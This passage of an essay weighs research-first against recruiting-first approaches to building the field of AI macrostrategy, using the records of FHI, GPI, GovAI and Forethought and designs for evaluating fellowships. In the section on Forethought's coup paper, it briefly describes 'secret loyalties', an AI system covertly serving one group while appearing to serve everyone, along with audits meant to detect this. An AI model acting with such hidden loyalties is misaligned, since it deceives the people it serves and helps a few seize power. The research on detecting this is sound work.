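Participants also shape what historians find. Stevens notes that bioethicists, or social scientists who worked among them, wrote most accounts of how bioethics began. They may leave things out; an essay listed on The Hastings Center's *Tuskegee* page argues that bioethicists rarely mention many notorious cases of research abuse. Funders also have reasons to tell a flattering story. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, presents Weaver's work as a lesson in how to use networks.

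Founding papers deserve particular suspicion, because any collection of papers that launched fields will include a few that were given that role only in retrospect. Nanotechnologists trace their field to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, and an article in the Caltech magazine that printed the lecture says people frequently describe it as the field's founding text. McCray points out that Feynman never did nanotechnology research. Other people developed the field's microscopes over the following decades, and advocates quoted Feynman because a famous physicist lent them authority.

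Even without these problems, four cases would be too few to give a success rate. A method that works half the time would succeed in all four cases one time in sixteen. It is also unclear how to measure success. All four fields attracted money and jobs, including nanotechnology, which got billions of dollars, but only in the legal movement did the founders' larger aims clearly survive.

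## The records of four research groups

Four organisations come closer to macrostrategy than any of the fields that historians have written about. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), both at the University of Oxford, have closed. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, began as a programme within FHI. Forethought is the youngest. People have moved between the groups. For example, Toby Ord worked at FHI and now collaborates with Forethought, and William MacAskill worked at GPI before co-founding Forethought. Most of the public record comes from the groups' own staff, often writing to commemorate an institute or raise money for one.

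### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted nearly nineteen years. Sandberg (2024), one of its long-serving researchers, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. He records how the institute's stated purpose changed. In 2005 it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". At a strategy meeting in 2011, staff said FHI was primarily about improving the future of humanity, and in 2014 they wondered whether to add "understanding". FHI had a trajectory-first aim, which its staff always meant to pursue mainly through research.

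By 2016 FHI required a question to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and its researchers had to have some idea of how to answer it. They had reasoned in much the same way when they moved away from their first big subject, the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2010 academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement, but FHI's researchers decided that AI and global catastrophes would matter more in the coming years. Either rule for choosing projects could have led them to switch, though a group that judged itself by citations and invitations would probably have stayed with enhancement.

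From its start in November 2005 to July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg admits that some of this work was done to satisfy grants rather than to answer the questions the researchers cared about, so the high count was partly a result of insecure funding.

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Researchers would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract people to it, and then let it go and move on to another. GovAI left FHI in 2021. FHI's administrator became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and LessWrong grew out of a group blog that FHI started in 2006. Sandberg also says that outside associates did "the lion's share of field building" on many topics, which makes FHI's share hard to estimate.

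The best evidence for the research-first approach is the rise in FHI's funding after the 2014 success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which grew out of one chapter of a planned book on existential risk. In 2018, Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, more than five times what its original funder, the Oxford Martin School, had provided between 2006 and 2014.

However, FHI's fame didn't attract the right recruits. Many people applied for jobs there, but staff often found them too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their work to anyone else's. FHI, the leading example of a group that grew through its research, concluded that it also needed to train people deliberately. In 2018 it started scholarships for doctoral students at Oxford and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute.

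In the 2020 EA Forum discussion about new insights in macrostrategy, one participant thought most people would learn more from a demanding job or degree elsewhere, supplemented by weekend seminars or short fellowships, than from years in an insular environment.

Staff turnover at FHI also spread people through the field. FHI offered new staff contracts of two or three years and renewed perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg says its junior researchers "have gone on to great things", but he gives no figures comparable to GovAI's or MATS's.

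FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money, and much of the 2018 grant went unspent. The lead researchers and most of the junior ones eventually left, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy. One small grant that the funder and the university had already approved took 308 emails to reach FHI's account. He also blames FHI for neglecting university politics, misjudging how its messages would come across, and having too little structure as it grew.

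The faculty did not make its reasons public, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. Someone who had worked at FHI pointed out online that GPI, in the same faculty and offices, kept hiring long after FHI had to stop. That makes it less likely that the faculty objected to research on the far future in general, but it doesn't establish what the objection was.

The closure therefore doesn't prove that research was the wrong strategy, but it shows that credibility with one audience can be of little help with another. Eight FHI researchers had received invitations to speak to the British Parliament, and Bostrom had addressed the United Nations, while the institute was losing the support of its own department.

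### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI took more care to fit into academic life. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. The institute's *History of GPI* describes two aims: to work on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and to encourage other academics to work on them too.

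In seven years GPI produced five books and well over a hundred papers, many in leading journals of philosophy and economics. Several of the papers argue against ideas that drew people to the field. David Thorstad, for instance, challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value and argued against the idea of a technological singularity. Such papers could change a trajectory-first funder's priorities, so she should want them, even though a group that chose papers to attract recruits might not have wanted them.

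The list is less useful as a measure of what GPI caused, because it includes papers by affiliates at other universities and by outsiders who published in GPI's working paper series. One affiliate, the economist Charles Jones, published "The End of Economic Growth?" in the *American Economic Review*. He had studied growth for decades and might well have written the paper without GPI. Adding up the groups' records would also count some work twice. GPI lists "Existential Risk and Growth" as its own working paper, and Sandberg describes it as an achievement of FHI, where Leopold Aschenbrenner was an intern.

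GPI also held 20 workshops, ran a summer fellowship, and had a training programme for people about to start doctorates in economics. Alumni of the training programme took up 14 places at universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. GPI doesn't report how many of them still work on its questions, and some might have got into these universities without the programme.

GPI's leaders became more cautious about the summer fellowship. GPI's departing director explained online that it took a massive amount of researchers' time, all at once each year, and that the best few participants accounted for much more of the benefit than the average one. Running it less often would lose little because doctorates take years. If it ran every third summer, an economics student who takes six years would still have two chances to attend.

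The same director expected most of GPI's influence to come from its network at other universities, and saw the amount of research already being done elsewhere as a sign that the field had matured. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI, and its published history gives no reason. The closure tests the director's view, because research in the network should continue if the field had matured, but decline if it depended on GPI's workshops and salaries.

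### GovAI

GovAI has grown to the size FHI once was. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 40 full-time staff at the end of the year and spending of $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure. GovAI's leaders want to inform decision-makers and train people to work in institutions that lack expertise, so they treat research and training as two parts of one plan.

The research team grew from 11 people to 17 in 2025. Most of its work is narrower than macrostrategy. One report found that building a data centre costs roughly the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. Another estimated that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make dangerous viruses and plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Officials and companies can use such findings directly. Markus Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, was also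 a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As Dafoe expected, written work seems to matter more now that governments are writing rules.

The training has grown even faster. GovAI's director writes that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025, while the report's section on talent gives 81, with no explanation for the difference. By the higher count, the number more than doubled in a year. GovAI also supported 15 Research Scholars, who stay for a year, and gave three former scholars longer-term research posts, so the training programmes supply some of the researchers who can later supervise fellows.

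About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. At that rate, about 49 of the 81 fellows of 2025 would have one. If half of those 49 would not have entered the field without the fellowship, the fellowships would add 24 people to the field. If the share were a tenth, they would add five. Even five is close to the growth of GovAI's own research team, which grew by six, although a new fellow usually has less experience than a new researcher.

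GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and accepted about one in 220. Some people may have applied more than once, and many were probably unsuitable. Still, training places and supervisors look much scarcer than interest, so another good paper that drew more people to AI governance would mostly add to the number of applicants turned away.

That reasoning may not apply to macrostrategy. FHI had plenty of applicants but few who could connect ideas across disciplines. GovAI can also give newcomers a manageable question about data centres or chemical weapons, but a macrostrategy group often needs people who can find their own. GovAI is now looking beyond researchers too, and in 2026 it planned a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, operations and management because the field needed more of them.

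### Forethought's change of plan

Forethought's founders launched it publicly in 2025. They planned to keep it small, grow it slowly and hire from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about the future of AI. They would write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and would not usually work directly with policymakers. They drew inspiration from FHI and gave senior researchers a good deal of freedom to decide what mattered.

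In late 2025, Forethought had nine people, six of them researchers. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for $3.9 million to expand until June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue on a smaller budget. For 2026, the larger budget was $5.1 million, with about 16 full-time staff, and the smaller was $4.1 million, with about 13. Part of the money would go to a new "impact function", staff who would help turn research into action and run fellowships and events to build the field.

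Forethought's *Donate* page offers an argument for putting research first. It cites the early work of Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano on AI risk, and claims that "good ideas just really did seem to win out". Forethought would hardly need an impact function if good ideas always won out in time, but those that take a decade may arrive too late. *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a Forethought funding appeal on the website Manifund, lists likely causes of failure, including producing good ideas that nobody acts on and being too slow if advanced AI comes extremely soon.

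Such a function is worth having if it does more good than another researcher would. A seventh researcher would raise the output of a group of six by about 17%. If people now act on 10% of the group's work, a specialist who raised that share to just under 12% would do as much good. In a group of thirty, another researcher would add only about 3%, so the specialist would only need to raise the share from 10% to 10.3%. This comparison assumes that every piece of research is equally useful and that pressure to find users doesn't change what the researchers study.

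One Forethought staff member wrote, in an online discussion about working there, that the function was still at an early stage and that they might not find a way to make it work. The same person hoped it would let researchers concentrate on research.

Others worried about the research itself. A fellow who had joined six weeks earlier liked the job but sometimes felt the team was just writing documents with unclear prospects, and missed the quick feedback of empirical work. The fellow also feared an echo chamber. Another researcher said the six of them had fairly correlated views. A third thought much of the work built on a narrow set of ideas about AI, and that colleagues might not notice when they had borrowed assumptions they didn't believe.

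A colleague replied that people at Forethought had mostly reached similar views independently and weren't deferring to anyone. Staff also disagree about the risk of AI takeover, about pausing AI development, and about whether the central argument of *Better Futures* is right. But they made these comments during a hiring round meant to attract people who thought differently, so they took the problem seriously. The problem becomes more serious as the group gains influence. Six people with similar blind spots can do limited harm by writing papers for specialists, but a successful impact function would spread their mistakes as efficiently as their insights.

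Some field-building has followed. According to 80,000 Hours, by May 2026 the MATS training programme had a Forethought stream focused on AI macrostrategy. This is useful because the field has so few places to learn, though 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people have used the stream or what they did next.

### From a paper on coups to follow-on projects

Forethought's April 2025 paper, *AI-enabled coups: How a small group could use AI to seize power*, is the best case for tracing the effects of a piece of macrostrategy research. It describes a threat that had received little separate attention and proposes ways to reduce it. One concern is "secret loyalties", in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. There are several steps between the paper and any change in the world, and the evidence for them is uneven.

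| Link | Evidence | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Davidson, a Forethought co-founder, discusses AI-enabled coups on 80,000 Hours' podcast | Public recording | Anyone can check |
| 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration as its second most pressing problem | Public ranking, with many links to Forethought's research | Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours told it the research was a main influence |
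| Staff at AI companies take advice on the risks | No company or decision named | Forethought, with partial support from Neel Nanda |
| A senior employee works on follow-up projects | Named person and described role | Forethought |
| Companies adopt safeguards, and researchers learn to detect secret loyalties | Plans for 2026 | Forethought |
| The risk of a coup falls | None | Nobody claims it |

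The second link is fairly strong evidence that the research changed what other people recommend. But MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. A recommendation can still matter because readers use the ranking to choose careers, but its effect on each reader is also uncertain.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, gave Forethought a grant. In explaining why, he wrote that the work on coups seemed to have been "somewhat influential" and that important people at DeepMind and Anthropic thought highly of Forethought, but he added that he hadn't engaged much with its research himself. Ethan Perez, who also does AI safety research, said Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own and had raised several areas of research that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered or prioritised. He didn't say whether these included coups.

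The employee is Stefan Torges, Forethought's Head of Strategic Initiatives. His work includes developing policy proposals and a technical agenda for auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. For 2026, Forethought also planned to help companies expand their security frameworks to include safeguards against tampering with AI systems. It planned to pass work on weaknesses in military command to organisations better placed to do it, as FHI did with topics that had outgrown it. This shows that the paper led Forethought to do more work on coups. It is much less clear whether other organisations have taken up that work or would have started it themselves.

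Forethought's wording also varies. On the same page, it says that its research "helped to catalyze" a venture capital fund for AI safety and "led to the creation of" the fund. The first phrase allows for other causes, while the second suggests the fund wouldn't exist without the research. The fund's founder, Geoff Ralston, could say which is more accurate.

In a 2026 comment on the Forethought appeal, a reader called Serhat argued more broadly that citations and podcast views don't show that any risk has fallen. He asked what evidence established how likely the different kinds of coup were, and how anyone could test whether the proposed safeguards reduce the risk. He also pointed to another Forethought paper, on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. Its estimates of the returns to research in computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold that determines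 whether the model predicts an explosion.

He is right that they don't, but his standard would rule out nearly all preventive work on events that have never happened. Outsiders could check intermediate outcomes. For example, a company might publish a policy requiring several people to approve changes to a model's training, and name the research that prompted it. Or an audit might find a secret loyalty that researchers had planted in a test model. Neither would prove that a coup had become less likely, but either would trace the research's effects further than podcast views do.

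### How many new ideas has the field produced?

80,000 Hours makes a much larger claim about macrostrategy as a whole. It thinks people probably wouldn't be considering many of today's most pressing problems if researchers hadn't explored big questions that seemed to have no immediate use. Its examples include AI welfare, wild animal welfare, and counting the interests of future generations when comparing global problems.

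The wild animal example depends on calling the economist Yew-Kwang Ng a macrostrategy researcher after the fact. He published his main paper on wild animal welfare in 1995, ten years before FHI opened. His work is good evidence that an academic can open up a neglected subject by asking an unusual question. It doesn't show that a dedicated macrostrategy group would have found the question sooner, or that funding one now would produce more people like Ng.

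80,000 Hours also gives MacAskill and Ord too much credit in saying they first emphasised the importance of future generations when comparing global problems. Bostrom was already writing about existential risk in 2002, and Sandberg notes that other people had considered the importance of human extinction before FHI did.

The case is better for AI welfare. Bostrom and Shulman wrote about how to share the world with digital minds, FHI started a programme on the subject, and a GPI researcher co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* in 2024. This was connected work by people looking for neglected problems. But philosophers had asked whether machines could be conscious long before this, so the researchers probably only brought the question forward by some years and had arguments ready when companies became interested.

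Participants in the 2020 forum discussion considered a shorter period, asking which major new insights macrostrategy had produced since 2015. One of them thought that early progress had often come from individuals who noticed something simple and important, such as how many more wild animals there are than farmed ones. This participant believed that most of the easy discoveries were gone by 2020, and that further progress would have to come from many specialists building on each other's work, as it does in established sciences.

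Another participant suggested that research groups may be most useful for screening ideas. Many ideas seem important at first, and somebody has to work out which are correct. Bloggers could spread the good ones, but checking them might need paid researchers. A group that did this well would have few discoveries of its own, so a list of famous ideas would understate its value.

These views limit the conclusions we can draw from 80,000 Hours' examples more than they contradict its position. Ng's paper and the early arguments about future generations date from before 2015, so both could be great successes even if the next researcher finds little. Someone deciding whether to fund that researcher should give more weight to recent work.

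Forethought's experience is some evidence that easy discoveries haven't run out. Its founders said at the launch that progress in neglected areas had been surprisingly tractable, as in the early days of effective altruism. Rapid progress in AI may have created questions that nobody had reason to study in 2015. But the founders were judging their own first results, and people had worried about AI and dictatorship before the paper on coups. The paper may have mainly turned a vague worry into a list of specific weaknesses, which is closer to the careful work the first participant wanted than to a major new insight.

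### What a change of strategy can show

Forethought's leaders see things that outsiders can't, such as which papers company staff ask about and which proposals go nowhere. They planned to stay small and write for specialists, but within a year they decided to hire someone to put their ideas into practice. They probably had a reason, and their decision deserves more weight than a prediction by somebody who has never run a research group.

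The reason is less clear. Good papers may have had too little effect by themselves, or so much that staff couldn't keep up with requests for advice. The leaders may have expected AI to arrive too soon for ideas to spread slowly, or found that donors preferred to pay for action. Each explanation fits what the leaders have said in public, but only the first counts against the idea that people will find and use good research on their own.

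Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders would add an impact function in 80% of cases where research alone was falling short, and in 50% of cases where it was doing well. Someone who initially thought the two situations equally likely should, on learning that leaders had added the function, put the chance that research alone was falling short at 62%. This is useful evidence, but it leaves a lot of doubt. We also can't tell from the decision whether the new function will work, and we can't compare Forethought with a version of itself that kept to its original plan.

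FHI had made a similar change when it began training researchers in 2018, and GovAI has expanded its fellowships quickly. The agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be, because GovAI came out of FHI, Forethought modelled itself partly on FHI, and all three have dealt with some of the same funders. Their leaders may have reached the same view for the same reason, whether or not it is correct.

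GPI's leaders, by contrast, cut back their summer fellowship to save researchers' time. Forethought hopes to save that time by giving the work to separate staff. But someone still has to teach the fellows, and in a field of a few dozen people, the best teachers are usually the researchers whose time GPI was trying to protect.

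## Studies that could decide between the two approaches

Surveys, histories and the records of research groups rarely show how many people would have entered a field anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who was new to the field, searched the published results of 17 AI safety training programmes for comparisons that might show this. None of the programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, although by her count at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. Most of them reject far more applicants than they admit and keep the applicants' scores, so they already have much of the data a comparison would need.

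### What to measure

The choice between the approaches turns on six quantities.

| Quantity | What to record | When researchers could know it |
|---|---|---|
| People moved per unit of spending | Newcomers in full-time work, and the full cost | 1 to 2 years |
| Counterfactual share | The same count in a comparison group | 18 months to 3 years |
| Retention | Who is still in the field | 3 to 5 years |
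| Quality | Ratings by judges who don't know who took part | 2 to 3 years, with a lot of noise |
| Work on the intended questions | Share of newcomers' work on a list drawn up beforehand | 2 to 5 years |
| Long-run effect | Intermediate signs only | Never directly |

Researchers can measure the first five for a fellowship, a book or a research grant, so a funder can compare deliberate recruiting with good research on the same scale. The trajectory-first approach most needs the last one.

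A researcher's quality is hard to judge early. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later revised the ratings. The average barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), which helps people find work in animal charities, combines quality and counterfactual share in one unit. One unit is the impact of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an effective animal charity. The group credited its online course with five units, based on interviews and rougher inferences. This figure makes the group's judgement explicit but doesn't test it.

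Counting jobs can also mislead. Suppose 200 similar applicants compete for 75 posts, and a fellowship admits 100 of them. If its fellows win 45 of the posts and the others win 30, the fellowship seems to raise the chance of a job from 30% to 45%, but 75 people are hired either way. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else they were considering and what they would have done without the person they hired.

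### Drawing lots among similar applicants

An oversubscribed fellowship could accept its strongest applicants, reject its weakest and draw lots among the rest. Because only chance separates the lottery's winners from its losers, later differences between them are probably due to the fellowship.

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) did something similar with American high-school students who applied to science and engineering programmes at an elite university. Staff ranked the applicants, and the university then generally assigned the highest-ranked students at random to a six-week, one-week or online programme. It assigned the others at random to the online programme or to no programme. The study covered 2,084 students, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*.

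Within six years of leaving school, 52% of the students who got no programme had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The six-week and one-week programmes each raised the figure to 64%. About 19% of those participants' degrees (12 in every 64) were therefore due to the programmes, which a study that followed only participants could not have shown. The figure for the online programme was 55%, and its difference from 52% could be due to chance.

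The best applicants were all guaranteed a place in one of the programmes, so Cohodes and colleagues had to estimate the effect of the two residential programmes indirectly, using the online programme as a link. Many students in the control group also attended summer programmes elsewhere, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Animal Advocacy Careers ran two randomised trials, one of an online course with 321 applicants and one of careers calls with 134. It turned down half the applicants to each, who formed the control groups. Six months later, the people who had been offered a service reported more changes in their plans or behaviour, but the control groups were less likely to answer the survey. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. Cohodes and colleagues also had a lower response rate in their control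 group, where 65% answered the first long survey, against 85% to 90% of participants, but they could find almost everyone's degree in college records. A study of fellowships could use public career profiles in the same way.

In reply to Thomas-Walters, someone at MATS argued against a lottery there because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, good mentors are scarcer than good applicants, and a weaker cohort could do lasting harm if advanced AI is only a few years away. These are serious objections to randomising a whole intake, but weaker ones to a lottery among applicants whom mentors can hardly tell apart. In an unsigned analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026) found that information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings cover only people who were admitted, so applications may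 be better at separating strong candidates from weak ones than these figures suggest.

One commenter suggested giving applicants who lose the lottery a certificate saying that they had been good enough. This would make losing less discouraging and might also make the study more informative. If certificate holders did as well as fellows, the benefit would come mainly from selection, which a programme could provide without three months of training.

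### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 30% of borderline applicants enter the field without a fellowship and 45% enter with one. A funder wants an 80% chance of detecting that rise (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.375. The result is 163 people in each group, or 326 altogether, and detecting a smaller effect would require far larger groups.

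| Rise to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 42 |
| 30% to 45% | 163 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,377 |

Few fellowships are large enough for a randomized study. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA takes 30, according to Thomas-Walters. MATS is larger. For summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants, made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another unsigned analysis. If MATS had pooled those 63 with the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers and divided them by lot into two equal groups, one cohort could have detected a rise from 30% to about 55%, and three cohorts could have detected a rise to 45%.

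Three cohorts would not be enough if many people in the control group found a similar fellowship elsewhere. If a third did, 35% of the control group would enter the field instead of 30%, and the study would need 376 people in each group, or six MATS cohorts.

Such a study would be harder to run in macrostrategy. The closest MATS track, policy and strategy, attracted 445 of the applicants. Mentors ranked 30 of them and 17 received offers, leaving 13 ranked applicants without one. If each cohort supplied 13 people per group, the study would need thirteen cohorts. Several programmes could pool their applicants, but the result would then describe an average fellowship, which might differ a good deal from one in macrostrategy.

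### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

If a funder supports every proposal above a certain score, applicants just above and just below the line should be similar, so comparing them gives some of the benefits of a lottery. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared such applicants among junior scientists who applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005 for R01 grants, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years.

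The economists compared 561 scientists who had narrowly won funding with 623 who had narrowly missed it. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on ten characteristics, including experience, past publications and citations. The NIH didn't always follow the funding line, so the economists also used which side of the line a proposal fell on to predict whether it won funding, then related that prediction to the scientist's later career. This removes the influence of whatever led the NIH to make exceptions.

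A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH grant system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Yet the near-miss scientists who stayed did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues think the departure of weaker scientists explains only part of this, and that failure may have taught the others something or made them try harder. A fellowship measuring its own effects should include every applicant who was near the cutoff, because if it compared only those still in the field, it could conclude that rejection was good for them.

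The economists also checked whether the near miss had changed what people studied. They compared the subject keywords of each later paper with those of the scientist's earlier work, dividing the number of shared keywords by the number of distinct keywords in the two sets. They found little evidence that it had. Under one definition of "popular", near-miss scientists were about 4 percentage points more likely to publish on popular topics, but that result weakened in a further check, and there was no clear effect under other definitions.

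Losing a grant therefore seems to have pushed some scientists out of the system without moving the rest to new subjects. This is better evidence about retention than recruitment, because the winners received money for projects they had proposed themselves, whereas a macrostrategy fellowship requires people to take up something new. The two groups' funding also differed less than one might expect. Over the first five years, near-miss scientists who stayed received only $0.27 million less from the NIH than winners who stayed, so many of them must have won grants soon afterwards.

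Thomas-Walters proposes a similar study of fellowships, using old application scores and public records to see who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the application decision. It would be cheap and quick, though programmes would need a proper basis for using the data. One commenter worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish only a favourable result. Publicly registering the method and outcome measures beforehand would make that harder.

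The main weakness is sample size. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* concludes that cut-off studies typically need three to four times as many people as randomised ones. On that basis, detecting the rise from 30% to 45% would take roughly 490 to 650 people in each group. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, which used data from four earlier studies, puts the multiple at 9 to 17. The multiple for fellowships could differ, but one programme is unlikely to have enough applicants.

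MATS would also have trouble finding a usable cutoff. It used a numerical score to decide which applicants mentors would see, but applicants who barely passed that stage almost never got a place, so passing changed little for them. The final choice depended on separate rankings by many mentors.

Any result would apply only to borderline applicants. Someone who has worked with ML4Good, another training programme, said that it runs mainly for the best three of about fifteen participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help, though neither had data. A lottery among borderline applicants has the same limitation, so both designs are better at showing whether to add ten places than whether to run the programme at all.

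### Comparing topics with and without a major report

Fellowship studies can't show whether good research draws people in, because testing that requires comparing topics. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) provides a model, although it studied prizes. It matched each topic associated with a prizewinner to five others in the same discipline that had grown at about the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures including papers, citations and newcomers.

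Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were gaining 37% more newcomers than the matched ones. If the prizes caused the whole difference, they accounted for 0.37/1.37, or 27%, of the newcomers to those topics. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused all of it. A prize committee, like a researcher who writes a landmark paper, may have picked a topic that was about to grow quickly anyway.

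To apply the method to macrostrategy, researchers could list several dozen neglected questions now, note which ones receive a major report over the next two years, and match each to similar questions that don't receive one. Five years later, they would count newcomers by a rule fixed at the start. The numbers would be tiny, because if a question normally attracts five newcomers in that time, a 37% increase is about two people. Newcomers might also come from the matched questions, which would widen the difference between the two groups without enlarging the field.

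A funder with twenty good proposals for reports and money for ten could choose the ten by lottery, then follow all twenty topics. This would remove the bias that arises when authors choose promising topics. It would be the most direct test of the research-first approach, but with only ten topics in each group, it would probably detect only a very large effect and might miss the rare exceptional paper.

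### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

The trajectory-first approach depends on people being able to estimate what projects will achieve. A funder can test part of that ability by recording forecasts before making grants, such as the probability that a government will adopt a proposal within three years, or that at least five people will be working full-time on the topic. Someone with no stake in the results would later check the forecasts against what happened.

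A simple way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that four of twenty projects succeed. Giving every project a 20% chance would score 0.16, while giving the four successes 50% and the sixteen failures 10% would score about 0.06. If a funder's staff can't beat the forecast that gives every project the same chance, over many projects, they have little reason to rank projects by their estimates, and the case for following the research-first rule within an important subject gets stronger.

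A forecaster could score well even if the projects caused nothing, for example by correctly predicting that a government will pass a law it would have passed anyway. Forecasters should therefore give two probabilities for each outcome, one if the project is funded and one if it isn't. Only one of the two can be checked for any project, but if the funder chooses projects by lottery, it can compare the average predicted difference with the actual difference in outcomes between funded and unfunded projects.

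People who record their predictions can also see when they have been too optimistic, as Animal Advocacy Careers was about the results of its trials. However, only forecasts about the near future can be scored soon, and someone who is good at predicting whether a law will pass next year may have no idea what effects it will have in a century.

### Signs of a changed trajectory

Nobody can observe a trajectory change while deciding what to fund, because the outcome lies too far ahead. Even a historian in the distant future would have no second civilisation to compare with ours. A study therefore has to use intermediate signs, such as new government policies, company commitments or rules in an institution's procedures.

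A public promise is the weakest of these signs because it is easy for a company to make. A written rule that names the person responsible for enforcing it is stronger, and the strongest sign is a decision that the company disliked and would not have made without the rule. Researchers who plan to count policies could decide beforehand how much weight to give each kind of sign.

Even a rule that works may not last. If governments repeal 10% of the remaining rules each year, only about 12% will survive for twenty years. A project that raises the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points would then raise the chance that the rule is in force twenty years later by about 2.4 points. The 10% is invented, but researchers could estimate the real rate by checking what became of similar rules from the 1990s and 2000s. Such a study would take months and would help anyone who uses policies as a sign of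 lasting change.

An apparent sign of success can also come from a harmful change. The commenter from MATS noted serious disagreement over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. Counting papers or jobs would treat that work as a success even if it has been bad for safety. Similarly, a count of adopted policies would include a law that entrenches one country's control of space. Reviewers who disagree about values should therefore judge whether a change is an improvement separately from whether it happened.

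The choice of which signs of success to measure can also favour one approach. Lobbying for a treaty clause leaves a visible result if it works, whereas a paper that persuades a government to drop a harmful plan may leave none. When grants depend on whether policies are adopted, researchers also have a reason to propose what officials already planned to do.

### When a study is worth its cost

A study is useful to a funder only if its result could change what she does. Suppose she has $10 million to spend on either fellowships or research grants. The grants would produce 50 units of useful work. The fellowships would produce 100 units if their counterfactual share is high and 30 if it is low, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Without a study, she would choose the fellowships, which have an expected value of 65 units.

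If a study were certain to be right, she would choose fellowships half the time and research grants the other half, for an average of 75. Paying for the study would leave less money for grants, so it would be worth at most about $1.3 million. A study that is right 80% of the time raises the average to 68 and is worth up to about $440,000. One that is right only 70% of the time is worth nothing to her, because even after an unfavourable result the fellowships would have an expected value of 51 and she would still choose them.

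Several funders can use the same result. If together they planned to spend $70 million on the same terms, the study with 80% accuracy would be worth about $3.1 million. Its direct costs could be far lower. For example, paying 326 applicants $50 each to answer a survey, as one commenter suggested, would cost $16,300 before staff time.

Delay can matter more than the study's price. In this example, if waiting for the result made the money 5% less useful, the average would fall from 68 to 64.6, and she would do better to fund fellowships immediately, even if the study were free. A funder who expects advanced AI within a few years should therefore start with old application records and run any lottery during an intake she would have paid for anyway.
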